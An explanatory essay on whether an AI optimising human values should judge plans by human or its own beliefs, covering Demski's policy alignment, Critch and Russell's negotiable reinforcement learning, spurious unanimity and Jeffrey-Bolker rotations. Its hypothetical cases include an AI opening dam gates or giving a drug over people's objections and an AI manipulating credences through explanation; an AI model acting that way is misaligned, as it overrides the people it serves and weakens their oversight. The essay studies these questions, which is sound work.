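# Should an AI that optimises human values rely on human beliefs?

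## What does it mean for an AI to optimise human values through human beliefs?

An AI system that acts on a person's behalf needs values (how good or bad each possible result would be for that person) and beliefs (which results its actions will lead to). In value learning, a long-standing approach to building such systems, the values come from the human and the beliefs come from the AI. The case for this division is that a capable AI may well know more than people do about how to get them what they want. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against it and proposed that the AI should take its standard of belief from the human as well, and choose the actions that the human would expect to turn out best.

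### Credences, utilities and policies

The terms come from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. A walker might assign 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, −5 to getting soaked, and 6 to any walk with an umbrella. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence that it will happen.

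If the walker's credence in rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5 and taking it has 6, so the walker takes it. At a credence of 0.2, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 7 and the walker leaves it at home, although the walker's tastes have not changed. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general rule that an agent chooses an act that maximises the credence-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes.

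A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does for each set of information it might have. For example, a walker can adopt the policy of taking an umbrella if the forecast mentions rain, and not otherwise, before looking at any forecast.

People's credences go wrong through noise, bias and incoherence. Noise is random error that would average out over repeated judgements, as when a cook guessing the weight of flour is sometimes 20 grams over and sometimes 20 grams under. Bias is error in a consistent direction, which does not average out, as when a commuter always allows twenty minutes for a half-hour trip. Credences are incoherent when they break the laws of probability. For example, it is incoherent to think "it will rain and the bus will be late" is more likely than "the bus will be late", because the first cannot happen without the second.

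### Two designs

The *value learning* page on LessWrong, an online forum, traces the idea to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single fixed one, and it gives each a probability based on its interactions with the world so far.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a later formal version, a game between a human, who knows what is valuable, and a robot, which does not but receives the same payoff as the human. In one example the two make office supplies. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. The robot does best by acting on its average estimate of θ. It should make ninety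 paperclips if the estimate is above 5/9, ninety staples if it is below 4/9, and fifty of each in between.

The robot in this game is uncertain only about what the human wants. Neither player doubts that an attempt to make paperclips will produce paperclips, because they share one probability distribution over starting conditions and one model of how actions change the world. Newer work on such "assistance games" still focuses on hidden goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the problem up to about 10^400 possible settings of the human's reward, which the assistant cannot observe. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks, and again assumes that both players know the starting distribution. Assuming shared beliefs is a reasonable simplification for studying how an AI learns goals, but it excludes the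 case Demski cares about, in which the human and the AI agree on the goal but disagree about what will happen.

To state that case, write $U_H$ for the human's utility function, $P_H$ for the human's credences and $P_{AI}$ for the AI's own. The value-learning agent learns $U_H$ and maximises its expectation under $P_{AI}$. In the form that Demski uses for the comparison, it picks the action $a$ that gives the largest value of

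$$\sum_s P_{AI}(s \mid \text{the AI takes } a \text{ in information state } e)\; U_H(s)$$

where $s$ runs over all the ways the world might turn out. Policy alignment, Demski's name for his alternative, picks the action that gives the largest value of

$$\sum_s P_H(s \mid \text{the AI takes } a \text{ in information state } e)\; U_H(s).$$

The only difference is whose credences do the weighting.

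The condition to the right of the bar is that the AI takes action $a$ if it finds itself in state $e$. Suppose that $e$ is a laboratory result that only the AI has seen. A person can still assess the condition without having seen the result. An ordinary decision-maker would first revise their credences in light of the result and then compare actions, but the second formula leaves $P_H$ as it was before the result came in. Decision theorists call this an updateless evaluation, meaning one that ranks whole policies by credences held before the evidence arrives. Demski made the value-learning agent updateless too, so that nobody could blame its failures on ordinary updating, though he did not think this mattered much for his examples.

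The AI has no direct access to $P_H$ or $U_H$, so it cannot maximise the second formula directly. Demski calls any attempt to approximate it "policy alignment". On his account, the AI still needs its own beliefs to estimate what the human believes and wants, but it judges plans by the human's credences. Demski states explicitly that his formula idealises the human as perfectly rational, with coherent credences.

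Some early readers thought Demski was proposing a kind of imitation. Shah (2018) disagreed with the post in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, though he said he probably did not understand it. He gave what he called a strawman of the post, in which Demski recommended that an AI copy what people do, when it could instead infer the goals behind their behaviour and pursue those. Demski replied in the comments under his post that a policy-aligned AI can do things its human would never have thought of, since it may have far more computing power to search for plans that score well by the human's own credences. For example, an AI could use a delivery driver's rough estimates of the traffic on every road in town to compare millions of routes. It could find one the driver would never have thought of, without substituting its own view of the traffic.

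### The same values, opposite choices

Suppose a drug is worth +10 to a patient if it helps and −10 if it harms, while withholding it is worth 0. The AI has learned these utilities without error and must decide before another test can be done. Its information state $e$ contains only what both the AI and the patient fully expected, so updating on it would change neither's credences. The AI's credence that the drug helps is 0.9, and the patient's is 0.2.

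Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = +8 under the AI's credences and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6 under the patient's. The value-learning agent therefore gives the drug, and the policy-aligned agent withholds it.

If $p$ is the credence that the drug helps, the expected utility of giving it is 20$p$ − 10, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.5. The two designs therefore choose differently only when the patient's credence and the AI's fall on opposite sides of 0.5. If the patient's credence is 0.6 and the AI's is 0.95, for example, both designs give the drug. When the designs do choose differently, better value learning would not resolve the difference, because the AI already has the values right.

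The arithmetic doesn't show who is right about the drug. The patient ends up 10 points of utility worse off with the policy-aligned agent if the drug would have helped, and with the value-learning agent if it would have harmed. If the two credences were swapped, the policy-aligned agent would give the drug even though it rates the drug at −6 based on its own beliefs.

### Three uses of human beliefs

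The question whether an AI should "rely on human beliefs" runs together several things, and a value-learning agent can happily do some of them.

An AI can treat human beliefs as evidence about the world. The patient's credence of 0.2 may rest on something the AI has never seen, such as a bad reaction years ago. On learning of the patient's doubts, the AI might lower its own credence from 0.9 to 0.6 and still give the drug, since doing so has an expected utility of +2. If it lowered its credence to 0.4, the expected utility would be −2 and it would not give the drug. Either way, it acts on $P_{AI}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting that calls for this kind of inference. The human observes a hidden state of the world, the assistant observes only what the human does, and the two interact over many rounds.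 In the long run, the paper's algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint policy would have achieved, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. Because the human in this model has seen the truth, deferring to human information is much less controversial than in the drug case.

An AI can also use human beliefs to infer values from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can holds tuna. An observer who knows what Ben believes about the can is much better able to tell which. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the idea to people who evaluate an AI's behaviour, whose feedback depends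 on what they believe the AI did, given what they could observe. With a full model of how they form those beliefs, one can infer their values from the feedback, though some ambiguity generally remains. In the drug case, knowing that the patient's credence is 0.2 keeps the AI from mistaking a refusal for indifference to health. For this purpose, the AI needs to know what the patient believes but does not need to believe it too.

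Policy alignment goes further and makes human beliefs the standard by which the AI judges plans. Another of de Font-Reaulx's examples shows how much this differs from using beliefs to understand what a person values. A person values smoking only because they falsely believe that it has a negligible effect on their health. An AI might understand this person perfectly, including that they would not smoke if they knew better, and still have to decide whether to help them smoke. De Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

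The dispute is mainly about this use of beliefs as a standard. *The Pointers Problem* (Demski, 2021) describes a plan that much value-learning research assumes. A system learns a model of people that splits into a utility function, a probability distribution and a model of their irrationality, and someone then combines the utility function with better beliefs and a less irrational way of deciding. The plan uses human beliefs to extract the values and then discards the beliefs. It also presupposes that the two can be separated, which is a further point of dispute. Demski's own proposal, restated in the same post, is that an AI should try to follow a policy that humans expect to accomplish good things.

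### Where the proposal came from

Demski wrote the 2018 post after a conversation with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then working on the difficulty of inferring human values. Demski had claimed that an AI which learns a person's utility function and tries to optimise it is still not perfectly aligned with that person, and Armstrong challenged him to give specific examples. Demski first called the post "Policy Approval", but renamed it when Wei Dai, a commenter, suggested "policy alignment" as a counterpart to "value alignment".

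Demski reports that the idea came from a conversation with Andrew Critch, but gives no details about it. Critch had published a closely related result the year before. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how a machine should act for two people who differ in both their utilities and their beliefs. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. He showed that such a policy must use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person.

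*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and 10% that it is green, and Bob's credences are the reverse. Suppose a robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob, whereas an even split would give each of them 20. Both prefer the robot's policy, but only because each judges it by their own beliefs. Under any single credence about the colour, at least one of them would expect 15 or less, so a robot that judged the policy only by its own beliefs could not explain why both prefer it.

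The result does not automatically apply to one person and one AI. Critch's two people have to agree on a machine before it is built, and each has a reason to refuse one that ignores their own beliefs. Demski applies the same rule to a machine that serves only one person. There, the other set of beliefs belongs to the machine, which may be better informed than the person.

Demski himself raises the objection that human beliefs are of low quality, so an AI that judges plans by them may choose bad plans. He replies that such an AI would mostly act as if it had learned from its evidence, and that it could run trusted algorithms, which are procedures whose conclusions the human would rather see acted on than their own. But he also grants that human credences are probably incoherent. The AI must therefore still work out what in $P_H$ is irrational and what is real, and it is unclear how it could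 do that without judging by its own beliefs again.

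## Why use human beliefs if the AI's own are more accurate?

Suppose a hundred patients face the drug decision described above, and the AI's credence of 0.9 proves accurate, so the drug would help ninety and harm ten. The value-learning agent treats them all and gains 90 × 10 − 10 × 10 = 800 points of utility. The policy-aligned agent treats nobody and gains nothing. If the AI's credences are more accurate, then judging its plans by less accurate ones leaves the people it serves worse off, and the case for policy alignment has to rest on something other than accuracy. Demski's arguments concern disagreements that nobody has time to settle and AI systems whose accuracy nobody can check. Another argument, from Critch and Russell, concerns people who disagree with each other and have to share one machine.

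### A plan that people expect to end badly

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski describes an AI that has found a plan which, on its evidence so far, looks very likely to have many good consequences. The people it serves think the plan is very likely to have many bad ones. They disagree because they started from different assumptions, not simply because one side knows more. The AI must decide before there is time to test the hypotheses that divide them.

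Suppose an AI runs a dam during a storm. It calculates that opening the gates now will spare the town downstream a much worse flood later. The engineers expect the release itself to flood the town. The reservoir will overflow in ten minutes, too soon for either side to check the other's model. A value-learning agent opens the gates over the engineers' protests, and a policy-aligned agent keeps them shut. Demski thinks the policy-aligned agent does the right thing in such a case.

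Since a policy-aligned AI still relies on $P_{AI}$ to estimate $P_H$ and $U_H$, Demski asks whether these estimates could reintroduce the same disagreement. He thinks the danger is smaller, because the AI would open the gates against the engineers' wishes only if it misjudged the engineers' beliefs or values. A value-learning agent could do so just by being wrong about the river.

The AI's estimates of people's beliefs can also be somewhat wrong without changing its choice. If the patient's credence in the drug is 0.2 and the AI estimates it at 0.4, the AI still withholds the drug, since any figure below 0.5 leads to the same choice. And the engineers can tell the AI what they think in a few seconds. Estimating or asking works less well for plans that people have never considered. Demski admits that human credences may not cover some important possibilities, and that the AI's evidence may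 be a huge stream of data, parts of which no human could follow. The AI then has to guess what people would believe, so its choice depends much more on its own beliefs.

An AI that had learned $U_H$ would know that people want a say in big decisions about their future, and it might set up safeguards in advance, so a good value-learning agent might never get into this position. Demski grants this point. But unless people care about having a say above everything else, the AI would still trade it off against the other things they value. If overruling the patient lowers utility by 5 points, giving the drug is still worth 8 − 5 = 3 under the AI's credences. A loss of 9 would stop the AI in this case, but not in one where it expected a benefit of 20.

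Demski says that a value-learning agent can always resist people if it is confident enough that its plan is good and their opposition is irrational. A policy-aligned agent can rate its plan just as highly and still hold back if it estimates that people would prefer an AI that accepts correction, a property AI researchers call corrigibility. Demski adds that nothing guarantees the AI will reach that estimate.

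A commenter on the post proposed a compromise. If they had to choose a design today, they would build an AI that optimises human utility using its own beliefs, but asks for clarification when its choice departs too far from what people would approve. This seems sensible when there is time to ask, but in Demski's example there isn't. Demski replied that policy alignment surely has counterexamples too, though he expected them to be harder to find than those for value learning.

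The argument's main weakness is that it does not establish who is right when the AI and people disagree. Suppose that in a thousand yes-or-no decisions the AI errs 50 times and people err 100 times, with 30 of these errors falling on the same decisions. The two sides then disagree 90 times, and the AI is right in 70 of those cases. An AI that always deferred to people would prevent 20 of its own mistakes but allow 70 human ones. In any set of yes-or-no decisions, the side that errs less often overall is also right in more of the disagreements, though how often each side errs in practice varies with the kind of question.

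The value-learning agent already counts the damage a mistake at a dam would do, and if its credences are accurate, it gives that damage the right weight. So the fact that a mistake is worse than a missed opportunity adds little reason to defer to the engineers. Deferring makes sense if the AI's credences are less reliable on plans that alarm people than they are in general. They may well be, since faults in the AI's model are likely to show up in plans that horrify every engineer on duty. But the engineers cannot find out in ten minutes whether the credences are less reliable there.

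### Accuracy that people cannot check

Demski's second argument is that accurate credences are not enough if people could not reasonably accept them. A commenter summed up his post as the claim that optimising a utility function is hard even for someone who knows the right one. Demski partly agreed, because no agent can see the consequences of its actions in advance. It has to maximise expected utility, which is a poor guide if its credences are poor. But even if an AI happened to start out with credences that matched the actual universe exactly, people would have no reason to trust it. They might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Demski would call the AI aligned if its credences were justified and it could explain why in a way that people understood.

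The most direct objection to this came from a commenter in the same thread. Suppose an AI knows the winning numbers of a lottery, perhaps from running a very complex simulation of the world, but has no way to explain this to its owner. The owner, who doesn't know that the AI knows, would rather not spend money on a ticket. The commenter thought the AI should obviously buy one. Another commenter objected more broadly that the whole point of a cleverer helper is that it can achieve outcomes they could not foresee. They cared about being happy with the result, not about having their own guesses respected.

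Demski's answer depends on whether the owner thinks the AI is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. If the owner thinks the AI is calibrated about lottery tickets, they will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI is sure of the numbers, so a policy-aligned AI will buy it. An owner who thinks the AI is badly calibrated has no reason to want the purchase. Demski's formula uses the owner's credence that a ticket will win given that the AI has run its simulation and settled on those numbers, not their credence that a random ticket will win.

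Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2, the prize is $10 million, and a random ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning. A random ticket is then worth $1 on average, so buying one loses $1 on average. If $c$ is the owner's credence that the AI's chosen numbers will win, buying is worthwhile when $c$ × 10,000,000 is more than 2, or when $c$ is above one in five million. An owner who gives the AI a one in a thousand chance of being right expects to gain $9,998. So a policy-aligned AI will buy the ticket for almost anyone who puts even slight trust in its simulation.

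The dam has a much larger downside than the lottery. If a plan gains 10 points of utility when the AI is right and loses 1,000 when it is wrong, people would want the AI to go ahead only if their credence that it is right is more than 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. When the downside is tiny, the two designs will nearly always do the same thing, even though the lottery example makes policy alignment seem too cautious.

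This answers only part of the objection. If the owner were certain that the simulation was worthless, they would put $c$ at one in ten million, and a policy-aligned AI would pass up a winning ticket. Demski replied that people don't want an AI to act in ways that they have good reason to believe are unreliable. That reply is fair when the distrust is well founded, but much weaker when the AI is in fact reliable and the owner has no basis for distrusting it.

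The commenter who raised the lottery would consider the job done if someone could magically give an AI true beliefs and the true human utility function, even if the AI could never justify itself to anyone. They agreed that such an AI would not be aligned in Demski's sense. Demski also doubted that a person's utility function makes sense apart from their beliefs. But the commenter didn't think anyone could build such an AI, and for practical reasons they broadly supported Demski's objective of an AI that people have good grounds to trust.

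The commenter also worried about explanation. A policy-aligned AI might outdo people by explaining its plans until they approved, but the explanations would change their credences, so the AI would be aligned to something it can manipulate. Demski wants the AI to explain, in terms that people understand, why its credences are right, but people sometimes find bad explanations convincing too.

The argument from trust is strongest for one-off decisions. When an AI has made hundreds of similar forecasts, people can compare them with what happened. If the record is good, people's own credences will favour acting on the AI's, and the two designs will behave alike. A new kind of plan has no such record, so people have to rely on general reasons for thinking the AI reliable or not. Policy alignment then makes the AI's choice depend on how good those reasons seem to them.

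### People who have to share one machine

So far we have considered an AI that serves one person, or one group with a single view. When two people, companies or states want to build an AI together, each side will compare the proposed AI with what it would do if the talks failed. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch explained that this is why he cares about Pareto optimality. If a plan could be made better for one side without making it worse for the other, the first side may leave the talks when the better plan would have kept it there. Much of what worries him is rivalry between nations. Critch and Russell warn that if two nations cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI should do, each may race to build its own and have less time to make it safe.

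An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers parties who share the same beliefs. A Pareto-optimal policy for them maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights stay fixed. Critch and Russell proved that this fails when beliefs differ. For two people, A and B, their machine must instead pick the action $a$ that gives the largest value of

$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[U_A \mid o, a] \;+\; w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[U_B \mid o, a]$$

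Here $o$ is everything the machine has observed, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two people's initial weights. $P_A(o)$ is the probability A gave to those observations in advance, given what the machine did. $E_A[U_A \mid o, a]$ is the utility A would expect from action $a$ after updating on the observations. So the machine judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better.

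In the cake example, Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, Bob is 90% sure it is green, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, an even split scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. So Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and, by the same calculation, Bob gets it if it is green. This policy amounts to a bet on the colour, and both preferred it to an even split.

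No fixed weights can produce this. If Alice's weight is always $r$ and Bob's is 1 − $r$, the robot compares 30$r$, 20 and 30(1 − $r$) whatever the colour. It gives Alice everything if $r$ is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if $r$ is below 1/3, and splits the cake in between. When $r$ is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between two options, but no tie-breaking rule gives both people the 27 that each expects from the bet.

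The shift in weight compounds over time. If the robot divides three cakes whose colours both people expected to be independent, and all three turn out to be red, the weights become 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1 in Alice's favour. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) named the framework in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and built a simple agent of this kind to study its behaviour in a simple environment. As Critch described it to Filan, such a machine settles a small bet between its owners at every step.

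Two people who disagree would both choose a machine that used their beliefs over one that ignored them. This seems to support policy alignment, but their agreement may not show that the machine is any good for them.

### Spurious unanimity

Someone with no view about the cake's colour would have a credence of 0.5 that it is red. At that credence, the bet is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to Alice and 15 to Bob, while the even split is worth 20 to each, so both would be better off sharing. Whatever the colour, the bet yields 30 points of utility in total and the split yields 40. Alice and Bob each expect to win the bet, but they cannot both be right to be so confident.

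Welfare economists, who judge social arrangements by how people fare under them, call this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) criticises the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people agree on a choice but have conflicting reasons for it. He gives the example of an international organisation that offers to build a bridge from a poor, traditional country to its fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they see as backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin argues that the organisation should not use this unanimous support to justify the bridge.

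Mongin argues that a preference alone doesn't give an outside observer a reason to favour anything. The observer has to look at why people hold it, and here their reasons conflict, so their agreement doesn't commit the observer either to building the bridge or to not building it. Mongin stresses that the people in his examples may all be rational, with coherent credences and choices that maximise expected utility. The objection therefore applies to Critch and Russell's idealised principals as much as to muddled people.

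*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker case. Two gentlemen may fight a duel or back down. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. With a probability $p$ of winning, fighting has an expected value of $p$ − 5(1 − $p$), which is positive only if $p$ is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both want to fight. If they agreed on each man's chance of winning, at least one would back down. The paper argues that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but does not claim that the duel should be forbidden.

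The same thing can happen when people agree on rules. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters who have to choose a voting rule for an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both camps therefore welcome a two-thirds rule because they expect to win, but one of them will lose. Owners who agree in advance on how a shared AI will treat them are in much the same position.

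It is also hard for any single decision-maker to respect every unanimous preference. Mongin had proved earlier that an observer who does so, and who is as coherent as the people observed, must in general copy one individual's credences or one individual's utilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this kind of impossibility to a wider class of preferences. Critch and Russell's machine avoids the problem, but they prove that it acts as if a single weighted coin toss had settled both whose picture of the world is true and whose utility counts. With the cake, the robot acts as if Alice's interests mattered only in the world she believes in, and likewise for Bob. This makes it much less clear that the robot is being fair to either of them.

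Economists have looked for narrower principles that exclude the suspicious cases. Gilboa and colleagues require society to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the probabilities of all the outcomes involved. They prove that society must then use a weighted combination of everyone's utilities and, separately, a weighted combination of everyone's credences. With equal weights, a robot following this rule would have a credence of 0.5 that the cake is red and would split it evenly. Critch and Russell's robot does the opposite when it starts with equal weights.

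Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, see only their own and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who has drawn a white ball puts this at 0.1, because the number is even only if the other ball is also white. If both report that an even number is unlikely, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar problem for the restricted condition, which it calls "complementary ignorance". People may agree about probabilities only because each has different private information, and the condition still makes society go along with them.

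Policy alignment works well in the urn case, because the AI's information state includes both reports. Anyone who understands the set-up will give an even number a credence of 1, given both reports. So the AI can combine what the two people know without preferring its own beliefs to theirs. This doesn't help in the cake case, because Alice and Bob simply disagree and have no hidden evidence to combine.

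*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a more permissive test. An arrangement passes if everyone involved prefers it to the alternative, and if there is at least one belief they could all share and still prefer it. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. The cake bet fails because Alice prefers it to an even split only if her credence in red is above 2/3, and Bob only if his is below 1/3.

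A start-up deal in the same paper passes the test. Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of success, and Barry, an investor, thinks 30%. He puts up $1 million in return for half of the $10 million profit if the company succeeds. By his own estimate, he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million, and he would want the deal if he thought the chance of success was anything above 1/6. Agnes risks none of her own money and gains if the company succeeds, so she wants the deal too. The deal therefore does not depend on their disagreement about the odds.

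The test has a practical advantage for AI designers, since applying it requires knowing what people want but not what they believe. It also shows that an AI can use people's own beliefs without settling bets between them. A shared AI could offer plans that look good to each owner given that owner's beliefs, and leave out those that look good only because the owners' beliefs contradict each other. Vague beliefs make this harder. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), a reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state of the world, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Ann and Bob consider the same range of probabilities for the two states. If the range is wide enough, Ann expects to gain at one end of it and Bob at the other. Neither then has to concede that the status quo is at least as good, although the reform leaves them 40 points worse off in total in either state.

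Critch told Filan that he takes the theorem as a description of what Pareto-optimal machines do, not as advice, and that he expects bad outcomes if someone simply runs the formula. People would sign up because the arrangement looked great by their own beliefs. Those who turned out to be wrong would then lose influence over the machine, a little more with every observation. In his example, the software recording the interview doesn't respect privacy, and Filan knows this but Critch does not. Critch agrees to take part and later suffers for his mistake. But his false belief also made him willing to cooperate, and between nations the alternative to cooperation could be war. Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and getting people to agree at all, and he did not claim to know the right balance.

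Critch would prefer to let people share information before the machine starts settling their bets. The theorem leaves this step out, since Critch and Russell assume that the parties already know one another's beliefs and do not want to revise their own any further. Critch doubts that real disputes often reach that point. In his experience, when people who seem to disagree persistently keep talking, they always find some confusion or difference in information. If he is right, many of the bets in a real negotiation would disappear before anyone had to build a machine to settle them.

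The argument from shared machines therefore explains why people might insist on an AI that uses their beliefs, but not why they would be better off with one. The argument also changes when the AI serves only one person. An AI that has learned $U_H$ has no interests of its own to bargain for, so it and the person can disagree only in their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues (2004) find unanimity more convincing when people want the same things, and a simple mathematical fact supports them. If the patient's credence and the AI's both favour giving the drug, so does every credence in between. An AI that acts when both credences favour acting is therefore fairly safe unless both are wrong in the same direction. When the patient's credence is 0.2, however, the two disagree. The patient expects to lose 6 points from an AI that gives the drug, and will refuse to use it unless persuaded that its credences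 deserve more weight than their own.

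## Can an AI discard human beliefs and keep human values?

In the drug case, the AI had learned the patient's utilities exactly and could weigh them by its own credences. Demski doubts that anyone can separate a person's utilities from their credences so cleanly. One reason, from decision theory, is that the same preferences can fit many different pairs of credences and utilities, so there may be no single utility function to keep. Another is an argument by John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, that people value things as they appear in their own picture of the world, and an AI with a better picture may find nothing in it that matches what they value.

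### One set of preferences, many utility functions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1983), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey assigned both credences and utilities to propositions, such as "it rains this week". He called a proposition's utility its desirability. This is the average desirability of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. Someone prefers one proposition to another if they would rather learn that the first is true.

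The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far such preferences determine the numbers behind them, and Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the result. Let $P(X)$ be a person's credence in $X$ and $D(X)$ its desirability, on a scale where a proposition that is bound to be true has desirability 0. Then the following pair represents exactly the same preferences:

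$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\bigl(1 + c\,D(X)\bigr), \qquad D'(X) = \frac{a\,D(X)}{1 + c\,D(X)}$$

$a$ can be any positive number, and $c$ any number that keeps $1 + c\,D(X)$ above zero for every $X$. Changing $a$ only rescales the utilities, while changing $c$ shifts part of the preference from the utilities into the credences or back. Demski calls the combined change a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. The only other change that preserves the preferences is moving the zero point of the utility scale.

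Suppose a farmer has sown a field and thinks a wet week and a dry week are equally likely. A wet week has a desirability of +1 and a dry week −1. The forecast predicts rain before 60% of wet weeks and 20% of dry ones. With $a = 1$ and $c = 1/2$, the numbers change as follows.

| Proposition | Credence | Desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 1/2 | +1 | 3/4 | +2/3 |
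| It stays dry | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| The forecast promises rain | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

On both pairs, the farmer would most like to hear that it will rain, then that the forecast promises rain, and then that it will stay dry. The ranking of every other proposition built from these is also the same on both pairs, because $D'$ rises whenever $D$ rises. Any $c$ between −1 and 1 works here, so the farmer's credence in rain could be any number between 0 and 1, not only 3/4. If it were 0.99, the desirability of a dry week would be −50.

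A policy-aligned agent ranks the options the same way whichever pair of credences and utilities it uses, so it can ignore this problem. Demski counts it as an advantage of his proposal that the AI only has to learn the combination of credence and utility, which researchers at MIRI sometimes call "probutility". But a value-learning agent keeps the utilities and replaces the credences, so the choice of pair matters a great deal.

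Suppose the AI must decide whether to sow a similar field next year, and leaving it empty is worth 0. Under either pair of beliefs and utilities, the farmer is indifferent between sowing and not sowing. If the AI's own credence in rain is 0.7, sowing is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4 under the first utilities, so the AI sows. Under the second, sowing is worth 0.7 × 2/3 − 0.3 × 2, or about −0.13, so the AI leaves the field empty. The two utility functions lead to opposite choices whenever the AI's credence in rain is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the farmer's preferences give no reason to choose one function over the other.

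Preferences don't have to be split into credences and utilities. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a forum post, reports Vladimir Nesov's observation that two credence functions can represent the same preferences without any utilities. In the farmer's case, dividing the new credence by the old gives 1.5 for rain, 1.25 for the forecast and 0.5 for a dry week, which ranks them correctly.

Broome points out that the theorem leaves credences fixed in matters that are as good as no news at all, with a desirability of 0. If the farmer doesn't care how a coin lands, every pair gives heads the same credence. So the ambiguity affects the matters people care about, which are also where an AI's help would count. The rotation also becomes impossible if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. But Joyce (2000) notes in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that unlimited desirabilities produce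 paradoxes of their own. The ambiguity will therefore be the normal case in Jeffrey's theory.

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski describes an agent that wants to maximise love and cannot give any value to a world where love isn't real. The agent may seem to ignore evidence that love isn't real. One observer might conclude that it doesn't care what happens in a loveless world, and another that it considers such a world almost impossible. Both observers will predict the same choices unless two options are nearly equal in the love they would bring.

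The two observers would still want different things from a helper that was convinced love isn't real. If the first observer is right, the helper can do nothing useful in the world it believes in. If the second is right, the agent may have ordinary preferences about a loveless world, such as less pain and more comfort, which rarely show because the agent thinks that world is so unlikely. The helper should then act on those preferences.

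### What would settle the matter?

Watching the farmer learn doesn't reveal which pair is the right one, even though credences respond to evidence and utilities, at least idealised ones, do not. A forecast of rain should make the farmer more confident of rain, but it shouldn't make a wet week any better or worse. The forecast is three times as likely before a wet week as before a dry one, so it raises the farmer's credence in rain from 1/2 to 3/4 on the first pair and from 3/4 to 9/10 on the second. The desirabilities of a wet week and a dry week stay the same on each pair, and the two pairs still give the farmer the same preferences after the forecast.

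Evidence does help with the extreme version of the love case. An agent that merely thinks a loveless world unlikely will act for the sake of comfort there if the evidence for that world becomes strong enough, while an agent that doesn't care about that world at all never will. But suppose one agent thinks the two worlds equally likely and cares a thousandth as much about the loveless one, while another cares equally about both and thinks the loveless one a thousand times less likely. They will make the same choices however much evidence arrives, because each piece multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor.

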